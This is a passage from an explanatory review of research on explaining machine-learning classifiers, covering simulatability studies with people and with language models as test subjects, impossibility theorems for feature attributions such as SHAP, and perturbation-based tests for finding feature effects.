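| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two gains were statistically significant, LIME's on census records and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one would expect about one significant result even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed useful gains.

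The forward test is closer to how people use a global conclusion, because participants must apply what they learned from some cases to others. No method clearly helped participants on this test. Some said they struggled to remember what they had learned because they couldn't look back at the 16 examples.

An explanation can be correct and still not help someone predict the classifier's output in the counterfactual test. In one failure, Anchor explained a positive prediction with a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce it. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave no information about the output without "bittersweet".

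Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings did not predict whether participants would get the altered case right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods including LIME, SHAP, SAGE, Anchor and simple surrogates such as decision trees. They found that explanations made of feature scores had higher fidelity than those made of rules. Users found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical. If ratings are as poor a guide as Hase and Bansal found, this satisfaction is not evidence that users could predict the classifier's outputs any better.

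### Language models as test subjects

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that these models can get high scores while making little use of the explanations.

The researchers repeated and extended ConSim, a test that Poché and coworkers published in 2025. In each round, a language model saw up to 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, then predicted the classifier's output for 20 others. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts. They used six datasets, including film reviews, news and short biographies labelled by profession, and repeated each test with 50 different selections of texts.

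Some prompts gave a global conclusion about the classifier by listing the concepts most important to each class. Others explained the classifier's predictions for the example texts, either by scoring words or by giving reasons in ordinary language. The most important control gave the language model only a description of the task and the names of the classes.

This control scored above 70% on several datasets. A language model that always gave the correct label would score only about 50%, so the control's model must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%. It did so without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts misled both.

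Adding explanations changed few predictions. Explanations based on concepts or word scores produced small but statistically significant gains with Qwen-3.5-9B, the main language model in the tests. Two other models showed similar gains, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. On one set of film reviews, the language models' predictions matched the true labels almost 100% of the time whatever the prompt contained, although the classifier was wrong on half of the texts.

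Explanation quality also made surprisingly little difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both explanations led to an average score of 71.2%. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate a classifier, even when the model disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

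ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the language model can't solve the task itself. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, for example by linking "Class_0" with "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works or where it goes wrong.

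They recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the language model can't easily solve by itself. Differences between explanations were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The language models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

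### What attributions can't settle

People and language models might do badly in simulation tests because they misread good explanations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some explanations don't contain the necessary information in the first place. Their theorems concern scores for a single case, which they call attributions, and apply to any method with two properties:

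- *Completeness*: the scores for a case add up to the difference between its output and the average output on some comparison data.
- *Linearity*: if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained.

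Suppose someone wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem assumes that some of the comparison data lie outside the range of that small change. It also assumes that the classifier could be any member of a large family, which must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Then, for any rule that uses the scores to decide between the two answers,

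sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where these are the rule's worst success rates over the classifiers for which one answer is right and over those for which the other is. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a case at 5 has an output of 0.5. Between 4 and 6, classifier A's output rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while classifier B's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Outside this range, both have an average output of 0.25. The overall average is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3 for both, so the feature's SHAP value is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for both. The positive score shows that the output is above average, but not whether it will rise or fall as the feature increases. If the average outside the range were 0.5 instead, the score would be 0 for both, although both outputs change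 with the feature.

Researchers draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and coworkers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

The theorem covers the worst case, which ordinary training might seldom produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had indicated the direction of the effect and which features had large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to guessing on images.

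The impossibility theorem still allows some conclusions from SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' guarantee for features with zero scores holds because it uses the scores for every input in the shuffled data, and the theorem concerns what one can infer about nearby inputs from the scores for one case. The theorem also doesn't apply if the classifier is known to be linear, since SHAP then gives the right answer.

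*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes a different limit, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. For example, a faithful ranking puts x1 above x2 for the classifier x1 · x3 and below it for x2 · x3. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them or leave the order of x1 and x2 undecided. Someone explaining a single deployed classifier can avoid the conflict, because the ranking needn't hold for other models.

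Questions about nearby inputs have more direct answers. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient always shows whether the output responds to a feature. For larger changes, one can run the classifier on many altered copies of the case. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this works if there is a limit L on how fast the output can change. An output that moves by at least ε must then differ from its original value over a whole stretch of inputs, so random copies are likely to reveal the change. If the feature varies over a range δ, n random copies detect the change with probability

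1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each copy has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five copies find it 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 copies are needed to find it more than 90% of the time, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

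Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their planted shortcuts with a test of this kind that takes much less work. Adding the hospital tag to untagged X-rays and counting the changed predictions requires one altered copy per image and no heat map. The test works only if someone already suspects the tag, so explanations can still help suggest what to test.
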